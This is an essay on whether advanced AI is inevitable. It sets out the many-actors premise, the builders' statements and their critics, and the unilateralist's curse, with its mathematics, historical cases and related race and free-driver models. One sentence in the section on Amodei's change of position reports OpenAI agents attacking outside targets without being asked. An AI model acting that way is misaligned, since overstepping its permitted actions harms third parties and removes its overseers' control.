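# The unilateralist's curse and the claim that someone will always build advanced AI

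## The claim that someone will always build it

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that its arrival is inevitable. Their usual reason is the many-actors premise: so many actors could build the technology that at least one will, whatever the others do. A capable actor is a company, state or group that could carry out the project without anyone else's consent. If there are enough capable actors, the argument goes, one company that holds back cannot prevent AI from arriving and may only leave the work to somebody less careful.

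In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project goes ahead too often because any one of several well-meaning actors can launch it on its own judgement. Whether the curse proves that AI is inevitable depends on what people mean when they say that someone will always build it, and they have meant several different things.

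Advanced AI goes by several names. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a person across nearly all mental work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one far beyond that. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies.

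The organisations nearest to building such a system are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable current level. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Other actors can start from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) so that others can run and modify it. Such a release brings in groups that could never have paid for the training, although adapting a published model takes far fewer resources than training a better one.

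### In the builders' own words

Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, held a version of the claim before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015, when he ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn startup-like pay. Musk replied that evening that the idea was probably worth a conversation, and both men were among the founders of OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

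In 2019 Altman put the idea more bluntly, telling the New York Times that "Technology happens because it is possible." He was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the wartime effort to design the atomic bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who reprints the remark in his newsletter Obsolete, treats it as a Silicon Valley mantra. Taken literally, the remark is false, since people choose not to build many things that are possible. It also leaves out the many actors involved, their motives and their money.

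Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of today's AI, made the claim about his own past work. In an interview that the New York Times published on 1 May 2023, he expressed regret over his life's work because of how people could misuse it. Fortune (2023) quotes him consoling himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

Anthropic gives the claim as part of its reason for existing. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that the company expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions and was not confident that things would go well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, describes the company's decision to build AI despite this concern as "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", the world is better off with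 safety-focused developers at the frontier than with developers who care less about safety.

Amodei gave the fullest statement of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI can almost be said to emerge from the right combination of data and computing power, and that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, he argued that authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a halt.

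### A prediction, a counterfactual and a justification

These statements combine a prediction that some actor will proceed, a counterfactual claim that my abstaining changes nothing, and a conclusion that I am therefore justified in proceeding. Each needs separate support.

The prediction that someone will build a system can be correct even if one company's decision affects whether it gets built. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of somebody building the system is 99% if the company takes part and 90% if it stays out. A forecaster would be right to call the system very likely either way, but by staying out the company would raise the chance that nobody builds it from 1% to 10%. If the company is the only capable actor willing to go ahead, the prediction is true only because of that company. The company is then a pivotal actor, meaning that its choice settles the outcome.

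Abstaining also rarely makes as little difference as the claim implies. Even if a company's decision to abstain doesn't change whether AI arrives, it may change when it arrives, who controls it and how carefully its makers test it. Amodei concedes some delay with the phrase "nearly as fast", and the value of that delay depends on what people would do with the time.

Even if it were entirely true that someone else would build advanced AI, that alone would not justify building it. The justification also needs a moral premise, such as that a person may do harm if others would have done the same harm anyway. Hinton thought somebody else would have done his work, but he still called that thought an excuse and regretted the work.

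Altman in 2015 and Anthropic in 2026 made a different argument, which people easily mistake for Hinton's excuse. Neither said that taking part would make no difference. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to be first, and Anthropic wants careful developers at the frontier. Their argument requires that AI will arrive whether or not they take part, but that their taking part can change how it arrives. Amodei set this out most clearly in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. He wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that how it is built "matters enormously" in a world where "a sizable number of actors" can build it. He argued that a company that showed responsible practices were workable would push its rivals to copy them, and so could leave total risk lower than if the company had never existed.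 As evidence, he said that when candidates told rival firms they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, those firms became much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim, though the mechanism is plausible.

The position is coherent, but it requires the company to improve how AI arrives by more than it does harm by making AI arrive sooner. Amodei acknowledges the difficulty that leading the field gives a careful company more influence over the others but also speeds everyone up. The company also has to stay careful. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk that the ownership terms under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, which he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, might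 create. Two years after Altman had proposed that someone other than Google build advanced AI, OpenAI's founders could not agree that their own company was a safe choice.

Amodei adds in the November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping would make no sense for a company that relied only on the prediction that someone will always build AI, because the other builders would remain. His case for building therefore depends at least as much on his confidence that AI can be built safely as on the premise that many others will build it.

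### Three senses of "inevitable"

The word "inevitable" needs similar care. It can mean certain eventually, certain soon, or certain whatever anyone does.

The best-known claim of eventual arrival is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as research and development do not effectively cease. The conjecture is hard to argue with over a long enough period, but it gives no date and no reason to hurry. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026), a blog post of 31 August, calls the move from "eventually" to "now" a fallacy and compares it to reasoning that since I will die someday, I might as well die today. Borretti proposes that people say "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Evidence can at least bear on the claim that AGI is 5-inevitable.

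An event can be almost certain to happen soon and still depend on what people do. A half-finished bridge with secure funding is almost sure to open next year because its builders will keep working on it. A forecast that AGI will arrive within five years may likewise depend on investors, engineers and governments continuing to behave as they do now.

"Whatever anyone does" is also ambiguous. It can mean whatever any single actor does or whatever all of them do together, and much of the dispute about AI depends on which is meant. If ten taps are filling a bath, closing one won't stop it from filling, but closing all ten will. The many-actors premise is only about what a single actor does. To reach the stronger conclusion, a person has to add that the actors cannot act together, which is a claim about politics and enforcement. Amodei added it in January, when he pointed to the lack of an enforcement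 mechanism.

He also described an exception. He argued that the democracies could slow authoritarian states by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, and could use that lead to build more carefully, with a common legal framework for their own companies. If export controls can cause a delay of several years, then the date advanced AI arrives depends on policy, and his account treats only its eventual arrival as inevitable.

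### How Amodei's position moved

In September, eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments attempt coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluator proposal, whatever its competitors did. The other proposals require agreement from other parties.

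He gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Both reasons concern danger, and neither is evidence about how many actors could build AI or how willing they are to stop. He also thought that extra time had become more useful. In his view, slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His January judgement of what was feasible seems to have partly reflected how much he then thought a slowdown was worth attempting.

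Amodei said in September that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and in November he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, the benefits of the technology, and his belief that safe development is possible. He therefore still holds to January's prediction, but he has largely withdrawn one inference he drew from it, that nobody can do much about the speed.

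Altman also came to agree with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, and said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* in Outlook India reported that Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. His reservation applies the earlier prediction to research instead of release.

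### What two critics reply

Lovely argued in the Guardian in 2025 that human-level AI is not inevitable. In the article's opening, which he reprinted in Obsolete, he gave two common reasons people believe it is: AGI is too useful not to build, and if we don't build it, someone else will, less responsibly. He discussed these alongside the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that urges faster technological growth and derives AGI's arrival from the second law of thermodynamics. In his view, Altman and the accelerationists wrongly treat invention as a fact of nature, because technology comes from deliberate human choices that people can influence and have influenced before.

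Lovely's reply refutes the thermodynamic version of the claim, the idea that all the actors together could not do otherwise. It is weaker against the many-actors premise, because choices can be free and still predictable. Commuters choose whether to drive, for example, and rush hour is still easy to forecast.

Borretti disputes the claim by asking, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He writes that there are "de facto two frontier AI companies", both in the same city, and that each has to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward. The few people able to do the work move back and forth between employers, and the whole field has adopted the same methods in the same order, from larger training runs to human feedback to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Only the United States and China are competing. He argues that there was once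 a stronger case that nuclear proliferation was inevitable, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb and even North Korea managed to build one.

Borretti's count of two is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "sizable number of actors", and the many-actors premise depends heavily on which is closer to the truth. Some of Borretti's evidence also supports the other side. If all the companies share staff and methods, a rival can quickly replace any one that stops, as Amodei said in January. Concentration makes a joint halt easier to arrange, but it doesn't make stopping alone more effective.

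Borretti also answers three further arguments for inevitability:

- To the argument that AGI is too valuable to leave alone, he replies that humans would not receive the gains from a superintelligent economy, and that rich societies already give up valuable technologies out of caution, nuclear power among them.
- To the argument that China will build it if the West does not, he replies that if Western governments can understand why ASI would be catastrophic, so can China's, and that neither side has an interest in destroying itself.
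- To the argument from historical destiny, he replies that the same trend lines extend equally well to several futures that exclude one another.

The reply about destiny seems right. The other two depend on his conviction that ASI would end in ruin, so they will not persuade someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that careful developers can build it safely. A government that shared Amodei's confidence could fully understand the danger and still want to build ASI first.

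Borretti's last complaint is that executives who consider ASI certain and near conclude that they must build it first, whatever state it is in, while safety researchers who consider it certain look for ways to make it go well and never ask whether to oppose it. In January, Amodei called the conviction that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that someone will always build AI can also be self-fulfilling, because each developer that expects the others to continue has a reason to continue, and by continuing it confirms the others' expectations.

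## The unilateralist's curse and its mathematics

The unilateralist's curse arises even among actors who all want the same thing. People who rely on the many-actors premise, which depends on the number of capable actors, usually picture those actors as rivals. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols. Each nation judges separately whether the benefits would exceed the costs. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides in favour, and the average temperature drops by almost one degree.

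The release can go ahead even if no nation is selfish or reckless. Suppose it would do more harm than good, and each nation has an independent 95% chance of recognising this. The chance that all twenty recognise it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. There is therefore about a 64% chance that at least one nation misjudges the release and goes ahead with it.

### The model

Bostrom and colleagues turn the story into a simple model with N actors, any one of whom can launch the project alone. The project's true value, V*, is its net contribution to the common good, and it is the same whoever launches the project. Every actor wants the project to go ahead if and only if V* is positive, but no actor can observe V* directly.

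Each actor instead has an estimate, which equals V* plus an error, d. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution, so knowing one actor's error doesn't help predict another's. The cumulative distribution function, F(d), is the probability that an error is no larger than d. An actor launches the project if its own estimate is above zero, regardless of what the others think.

Now suppose that V* is negative. An actor launches the project by mistake if V* + d is greater than zero, which happens when d is greater than −V*. (If V* is −1, the error has to be greater than 1.) The probability of an error that large is

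p = 1 − F(−V*)

Each actor avoids the mistake with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N actors avoid it is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one actor goes ahead, so the probability of a mistaken launch is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

The same expression gives the chance of a launch when V* is positive, but then a large N helps, because the world misses out on a good project only if every actor underestimates it badly enough to hold back. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that the results are lopsided even when the errors are symmetrical, since a single mistaken actor can launch a harmful project.

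### How fast the risk grows

For their illustrations Bostrom and colleagues use errors that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of estimates then fall within one unit of the truth. A V* of −1 describes a project whose harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it, and a V* of −3 describes one whose harm is three times as large. The formula gives these chances of a mistaken launch:

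| True value V* | 1 actor | 5 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors | Actors needed for P to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 90% | 31 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 13% | 514 |

Bostrom and colleagues write that for a V* of −1 the probability passes 50% at just four actors. The formula gives 49.9% for four, so it takes five, but the difference doesn't affect their argument.

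How bad the project is matters at least as much as how many actors there are. At least one of ten actors will probably launch a project with a value of −1, but there is an almost 99% chance that none will launch a project with a value of −3. If each actor's chance of a mistake is very small, P is roughly N times that chance, so the risk with ten actors is about ten times the risk with one and may still be small.

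"Bad" here means bad relative to the spread of the estimates. A project could do enormous damage and still have a value of −1 if its value is so hard to judge that estimates vary just as widely. The curse is therefore worst for projects whose effects are hard to foresee, and weak for obviously terrible ones.

Multiplying P by V* gives the expected loss. With five actors, it is 0.58 units for a project with a true value of −1, 0.22 at −2 and 0.02 at −3. In this version of the model, moderately harmful projects have a higher expected loss than the worst ones, because almost every actor recognises the worst ones.

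That reassurance depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. They are more common under a distribution with fatter tails, such as Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation. For a project at −3, this raises the chance of a mistaken launch from 1.3% to about 7% with ten actors, and from 13% to about 50% with a hundred. The figures for the worst projects depend heavily on the shape of the tails, which nobody knows for judgements about an unprecedented technology.

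Bostrom and colleagues prove in the working paper that P rises steadily toward 1 as N grows, unless F(−V*) equals 1. When F(−V*) is less than 1, its Nth power approaches 0 as N grows, so P approaches 1. When F(−V*) equals 1, no error is large enough to make the project look good, so P stays at 0 for any number of actors.

The exception requires errors to have an upper limit and V* to lie further below zero than that limit. For example, suppose errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and +2. If V* is −3, even the most optimistic estimate is −1, so a million actors would all leave the project alone. If V* is −1.5, each actor has a one in eight chance of estimating a positive value, so at least one of ten actors launches the project 74% of the time, and at least one of fifty almost always does.

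Even where the theorem applies, the probability of a launch can approach 1 very slowly as the number of actors grows. With normal errors and a V* of −5, an even chance of a launch would require about 2.4 million actors. So the theorem alone doesn't establish whether ten or a hundred actors are enough to make a launch likely. Extra actors also add less risk than the formula implies if their errors are correlated because they rely on the same evidence, people or assumptions.

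### Why nobody has to be selfish or biased

The curse does not require selfishness, since all the actors in the model work for the common good and disagree only about what would serve it. According to the working paper, selfishness can make things worse because what benefits the actor may harm everyone else, and because the actor may overestimate the benefit to itself.

The curse does not require actors to be optimistic on average. The errors in the model average out to zero, but the most favourable estimate decides the outcome. If every actor were too pessimistic by one unit on average, a project at −1 would look to them as a project at −2 looks to unbiased actors, and the chance that at least one of ten would launch it would fall from 82% to 21%. If every actor were too optimistic by one unit on average, even a single actor would launch the project half the time. Bostrom and colleagues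 treat this danger as unrelated to the curse, since it would exist with only one actor.

Pessimism slows the curse but doesn't remove it, because the chance of a launch still grows with N as long as some errors are large enough to overcome the pessimism. The curse may sometimes usefully offset excessive caution by making it more likely that somebody goes ahead with a good project, but the working paper suggests that such cases may be rare.

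The problem is worse for irreversible projects, but it exists for reversible ones too. Other actors have to use resources to undo a mistake, which may do damage before anyone notices it. Actors who disagree may also waste resources by repeatedly undoing each other's work.

### The winner's curse

The name comes from the winner's curse, a problem in auction theory. It can arise when several companies bid for something that would be worth the same to any of them, such as the right to drill in an oilfield, and each has to estimate its value. Even if the estimates are accurate on average, the highest is likely to be too high, and the company that made it tends to win. More bidders make a large overestimate more likely. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that the other participants in an auction may include everyone in the world with an interest in the item. The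 winner has in effect learned that none of them would pay as much.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) surveys research reporting the winner's curse in sales of mineral rights and book publication rights and in baseball's market for free agents. The unilateralist's curse has the same structure, but a bidder wants something valuable for herself, whereas the unilateralist wants to do what is best for everyone.

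Auction theory also has a remedy. A rational bidder asks what the item is probably worth if hers turns out to be the highest bid, and lowers her offer accordingly, which economists call bid shading. Similarly, the choice of an actor who could launch a project alone makes a difference only if nobody else launches it, so the actor should ask what the project is worth in that case. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational actors could manage the curse this way without communicating, but they doubt that humans can usually do the calculation.

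*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the 2016 result is formally correct but holds only for actors who naively follow their own estimates. The post uses the example of scientists who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Suppose there are five scientists, the paper is as likely to be beneficial as harmful, and each scientist's private impression is right 75% of the time.

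A scientist with a favourable impression notices that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If they follow their own impressions, their silence means that all four have unfavourable ones. Her favourable impression cancels one of those, and the remaining three make the odds 27 to 1 that the paper is harmful, so she stays silent too.

But if everyone reasons like this, everyone stays silent whatever they think, and silence is no longer evidence of anything. Her own impression is then the only evidence she has, and she should publish. In the stable outcome, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time, with a probability of about 15% when there are fifteen scientists. The post's formulas then imply that a harmful paper appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all fifteen naively followed their impressions, but a beneficial paper goes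 unpublished about 18% of the time.

With rational actors, therefore, the probability that someone acts does not approach certainty as the number of actors grows, though they still make many mistakes. The naive model's accuracy depends on whether real people reason this way. The LessWrong post cites a study of federal auctions that found firms' behaviour impressively rational.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) found that participants acted unilaterally too often. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, and others had laypeople play games for money. Participants often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

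A second tendency had the opposite effect. People disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes held back from imposing an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, but the fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

In one game that Baldava describes in *Unilateralist*, a reward is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. The group must open box B if any member chooses it, and otherwise opens box A. Each member privately receives a signal that points to one box, along with the probability that the signal is correct. The larger the group, the surer a member should be before choosing B.

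Baldava built a computer simulation of the game and fitted it to the study's data. In his fit, people act once the signal is about 76% reliable, almost regardless of group size. The best threshold is about 75% for a group of three and about 90% for a group of ten. These are his approximations, not the experimenters' results, but they suggest that people do fairly well in very small groups and fail to become more cautious as the group grows.

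### The contrast with Condorcet

A theorem about majority voting seems to support letting many people judge a question, even though the curse can look like an argument against it. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that each member is more likely to be right than wrong and that their errors are independent. Later work, which the working paper cites, weakened both conditions. Members need only be right more than half the time on average, and the result still holds with some correlation between votes.

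Bostrom and colleagues call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of this theorem, which they state in terms of the group's average estimate. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, while the highest estimate moves further above it. With ten actors and the normal errors used in the table, the average estimate is typically off by about 0.3 units, and the highest is about 1.5 units too high on average. With a hundred actors, the figures are 0.1 and 2.5.

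If the five actors facing a project at −1 voted, a majority would favour it only about 3% of the time. If any one of them can launch it, they launch it 58% of the time. They have the same information in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the decision rule. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose the principle of conformity, under which an actor in this position becomes less likely to act alone by just enough to cancel the curse.

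### Spoilers

The same mathematics applies when a project or agreement needs everybody's participation, so any one actor, called a spoiler, can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the myth of the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld agreed to release if everything in the world wept for him. Only one giantess refused, and he had to stay.

In these cases the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome, so a good project can be blocked. If an agreement has a true value of +1, each member has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. If the agreement needs all of its members, it fails 58% of the time with five members and 82% of the time with ten. These are also the chances of a mistaken launch when the true value is −1.

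The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members, each of which can veto any non-procedural resolution. Bostrom and colleagues concede that some vetoes reflect national interests, but they think others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. In 2011, for instance, the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. A government's stated reason is weak evidence of its real one, so it is hard to know how many vetoes fit the model.

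If any one of several actors can launch a harmful project, an agreement not to launch it needs all of them, and each can spoil it. Well-meaning actors can therefore launch the project too easily and fail too easily to agree on stopping it, for the same statistical reason.

### Three historical cases

Bostrom and colleagues chose several real examples in which somebody went ahead, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but cannot show how often it operates.

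The clearest example in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home", as well as some hunting. The population exploded and destroyed large areas of farmland. As in the model, one person's action was enough, and he badly underestimated the harm. Unlike the model's actors, who are motivated only by the common good, Austin reportedly also wanted to hunt.

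Another case is the publication of the hydrogen bomb's design. Until the late 1970s, according to Bostrom and colleagues, people thought that only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny and so fuelled the Cold War. They pieced the mechanism together and published it in 1979, arguing that the benefit of ending this secrecy outweighed the harm of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to acquire the weapon.

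The number of capable actors, N, can be larger than it appears when people can work out a secret for themselves. Counting only governments would have given four and missed the magazine. The four governments' silence is also poor evidence that publication was harmful, because a state with a hydrogen bomb has selfish reasons not to help others get one. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

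They say the same about Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who noticed in 1939 that uranium fission released more neutrons than it took to trigger it, so a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell no one, and Bostrom and colleagues find it plausible that others made the same choice. When war broke out, he decided that the likelihood of a German bomb project made it right to confide in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say he unilaterally triggered the British bomb project by doing so.

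Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that the United States would use the bomb offensively. These were estimation errors of the kind in the model, and both made the project look better than he later thought it was. But he had decided to work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would get it first, and the model leaves out that kind of reason because it treats V* as the same whoever launches the project.

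## How the curse differs from a race and from clashing interests

Besides mistaken optimism, there are three reasons why an actor may go ahead when the rest would rather nobody did. One is rivalry, as in Rotblat's fear of a German bomb. The actor may also want a different outcome from everyone else, or may want to do harm.

All four look alike from outside, because in each case one actor proceeds and the others must bear the result. Two questions help to tell them apart: whether the actor would stop if it learned the truth about the project, and whether it would be content for somebody else to do the same thing.

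| Why the actor goes ahead | What the actors disagree about | Would better information stop it? | Does it matter who acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken optimism (the curse) | Whether the project is good for everyone | Yes, if it weighs the evidence fairly | No |
| Rivalry (a race) | Possibly nothing, since all may prefer that nobody goes ahead | Not by itself, and it may speed things up | Yes |
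| Different preferences (the free driver) | What outcome they want | No | No, as long as the actor gets the outcome it wants |
| Ill intent | Whether the harm is a bad thing | No | Usually not |

Real cases mix the curse with races and clashing interests. Bostrom and colleagues give news outlets as an example of the curse. If many journalists know the name of a murder suspect whom the police have not yet charged, the name becomes public if just one outlet decides that the public interest outweighs the harm. But that outlet may also have wanted to publish before its competitors, or may care less about a fair trial than they do. Whatever its motive, it would probably say it acted in the public interest.

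### The free driver

The twenty nations in the 2016 paper's geoengineering example all want what is best for the world. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the economist Martin Weitzman makes the more realistic assumption that each country wants what is best for itself. Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to leave it to the others, which economists call free riding. Reflecting sunlight with particles in the stratosphere is cheap. Weitzman cites rough estimates of eight billion dollars a year to offset this century's projected heating. A medium-sized economy could pay for that alone if nobody stopped it, and he calls a country that does so a free driver.

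In his model each nation knows exactly how much cooling it prefers. Any nation can add more at almost no cost, and he assumes that the others cannot easily undo it. The world therefore gets the highest level that any nation wants:

outcome = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

where x₁ is the level that nation 1 prefers, and so on. Suppose five nations of equal size want cooling of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 degree. The world cools by a full degree, and four of the five get more than they wanted. Weitzman suggests counting each unit of excess cooling as three times as bad as a unit of shortfall. On that scale, the total loss in this example is nearly four times what it would have been with no cooling at all. Other numbers could make the free driver's choice better than nothing, as he acknowledges.

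The arithmetic closely resembles that of the curse, except that the highest preference decides the outcome instead of the highest estimate. In both cases, an extra actor can raise the maximum but never lower it. Unlike with the curse, though, sharing information may not remove the disagreement. If the five nations pooled all their climate data, a hot country and a cold one could agree on every forecast and still want different temperatures.

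A vote in Weitzman's model balances the interests of nations that already know the facts, whereas a vote in Condorcet's theorem helps a group find the truth. Weitzman proves that if too much cooling is three times as bad as too little for every nation, requiring a three-quarters majority for each increase leads to the best level. In the example, four nations in five would approve 0.2 degrees but only three in five would go on to 0.4, so cooling would stop at 0.2. Weitzman calls the proposal almost surely naive, partly because countries have very rarely agreed to be bound by international votes.

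*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory test of the theory. Participants played a "public good-or-bad game" representing countries that prefer different temperatures and can each change the temperature for all. As the theory predicts, participants together used more geoengineering than was efficient, which caused considerable economic losses and increased inequality.

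In one version of the game, participants could also counteract one another's geoengineering. Abatayo and colleagues still found heavy losses and highly unequal payoffs, which suggests that the inability to reverse the free driver's choice is not the only problem. They attribute these results partly to strategy and partly to the participants' behaviour. When countering was possible, larger groups did worse than pairs. The result supports Weitzman's warning that cheap reversal would bring anarchy. Because the experimenters set the players' interests, the game can test how people act when interests clash, but not how sharply the interests of real countries clash.

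### Ill intent

A few people would go ahead with a project because it is harmful. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), calls them the apocalyptic residual: actors who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could ban the research or confiscate the materials, but he expects many cities would still be destroyed. Some people would act out of hatred, revenge or delusion, some to extort money, and some just to see what would happen.

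The calculation has the same form as the one for the curse, with a small chance of malice in place of the chance of a mistake. Suppose one person in a million would use such a bomb. If ten people had the means, the chance that any of them would use it would be about one in 100,000. With a million people, the chance would be 63%, and with ten million it would be a near certainty. Bostrom makes the same point about nuclear first strikes, which would be less alarming if only a handful of actors could launch one and only one in a million such actors wanted to.

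Malice therefore supports the many-actors premise only for technologies that are both dangerous and widely available. It has little bearing on a few companies that each spend billions of dollars on training, and more on what people could do with a capable open-weight model. The group can also be small if a single success would do enough harm. Bostrom considers a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

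Sharing the evidence wouldn't deter such people, and might tell them what to try. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, proposes reducing their number through deradicalisation. Bostrom thinks changing people's motives has limited promise and puts more weight on preventive policing and global governance.

### Rivals who share a catastrophe

Bostrom also suggests telling a mistake from a race by asking whether the actors would still go ahead if they could coordinate. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of destroying all life, and that ruling it out would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared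 that Hitler would not. They would not have misjudged the risk, and everyone might have agreed about it.

By contrast, if all the actors share the same mistake, they would go ahead even if they coordinated perfectly. In the unilateralist's curse, which falls between these cases, the actors would mostly stop if they pooled their judgements, because only a few of them are badly wrong.

David Tan, a finance researcher, has built a formal model of the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rival states that can each deploy AGI. The state that deploys first (the leader) pays a cost, I. With probability π its system is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and the leader wins a prize worth V. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. In Tan's main case the other state (the follower) gets no share of the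 prize. The expected payoffs are:

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the catastrophe too, although it did nothing to cause it. The term for the catastrophe therefore appears in both payoffs and cancels out, leaving a difference of πV − I. Each state prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

The table illustrates this with invented figures, a deployment cost of 10 and an 80% chance of success. It gives the value that the prize must exceed before a state would deploy to beat its rival, before deployment brings that state a net gain, and before deployment benefits the two states together.

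| Cost of catastrophe to each state (D) | To beat the rival | For a net gain to the leader | For a net gain to both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state there rationally deploys even though it expects a net loss. If D is 100 and the prize is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed. A larger catastrophe widens the region without discouraging either state from deploying.

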